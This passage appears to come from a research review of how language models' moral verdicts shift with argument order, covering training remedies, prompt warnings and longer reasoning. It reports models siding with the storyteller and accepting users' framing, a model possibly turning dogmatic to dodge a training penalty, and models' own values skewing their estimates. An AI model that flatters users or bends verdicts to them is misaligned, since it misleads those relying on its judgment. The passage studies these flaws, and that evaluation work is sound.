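| Verdict flips when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |

The trained model reversed its position less often but accepted the user's framing more often, and its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to base it on the nearest available premise, usually the one in the user's message.

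After training, the model was less consistent on a different task, comparing pairs of arguments written by people. Its preference changed with the order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training, so a developer who tested only moral verdicts would have missed the decline.

The four chosen examples reduced flips further without any training, but the table covers two prompts, one with examples chosen for the dilemmas and another with examples chosen to discourage sycophancy in the advice requests. The results therefore don't show that the examples behind the 2.1% flip rate also made the model accept the user's framing. The dilemma examples also made the model more likely to call clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable. It did so for 32 of 587, compared with 5 without examples and 103 with random examples.

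Some of the drop in flips may be due to less noise. The models chose their words partly at random, and a model with firmer verdicts would also change them less often between identical runs. The paper does not include a flip rate for identical prompts. The rates of accepting the user's framing are also uncertain, because the models scored their own replies. Scoring by a larger model gave much higher rates, 54.3% before training and 58.6% after, but also showed an increase.

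A more direct method penalises the model during training when a change in order flips its answer. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a decision model for European languages, reports that this penalty cut flips from 10.5% to 6.8% in the 4B version but also reduced accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. A weaker penalty had no visible effect on accuracy in the 27B version. Adding reordered copies of the training examples only reduced flips from 13.6% to 13.1%.

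A model could also avoid this penalty by becoming dogmatic, so a developer who trains on moral dilemmas would need to check that the model still responds to relevant reasons.

### Warnings and longer reasoning

Telling a model that it tends to favour later arguments is easy, but the model has to correct by the right amount. If it discounted the later argument too much, it would replace a recency bias with a primacy bias. The same warning could also strengthen the bias of a model that already favours earlier arguments.

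Tennant and colleagues did not test a warning or any other remedy. Paruchuri and colleagues tested two Gemini models and found that the effects of prompt changes did not transfer from text to visual reasoning. They conclude that prompts alone are unlikely to solve the problem. In Shnaidman's factual tests, a warning against unsupported user claims rarely restored the model's original behaviour. In Xu and colleagues' debates, a prompt to be less agreeable restored some of the last speaker's influence, but that helps only if the last speaker is usually right.

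Asking a model to reason for longer uses more computation, and the evidence that it reduces order effects is mixed. The four models tested on the moral dilemmas all had reasoning switched on, yet they still favoured the later argument when the arguments came in separate messages. In Igoe and colleagues' factual tests, reasoning reduced the primacy effect, but in one model it turned primacy into a slight recency effect.

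Reasoning can even strengthen a preference for one position. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated this preference in four small models as they chose between economic options. When the models explained their reasoning first, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen 3 8B, it fell from 0.31 to −1.14, so the preferred position switched.

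*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested cognitive biases more generally in seven models from four families, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning, and no model reliably became less biased when it reasoned for longer.

Longer reasoning may be correlated with less bias without causing it. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, found this correlation for Claude Opus 4.7 on eight of nine estimation questions. But most models reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that was bad according to their values. The position of the first estimate could therefore explain both the longer reasoning and the lower bias. To test whether reasoning reduces order effects, an experimenter would have to set the amount of reasoning, present the same moral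 arguments in both orders at each level, and compare the shifts with the noise floor.
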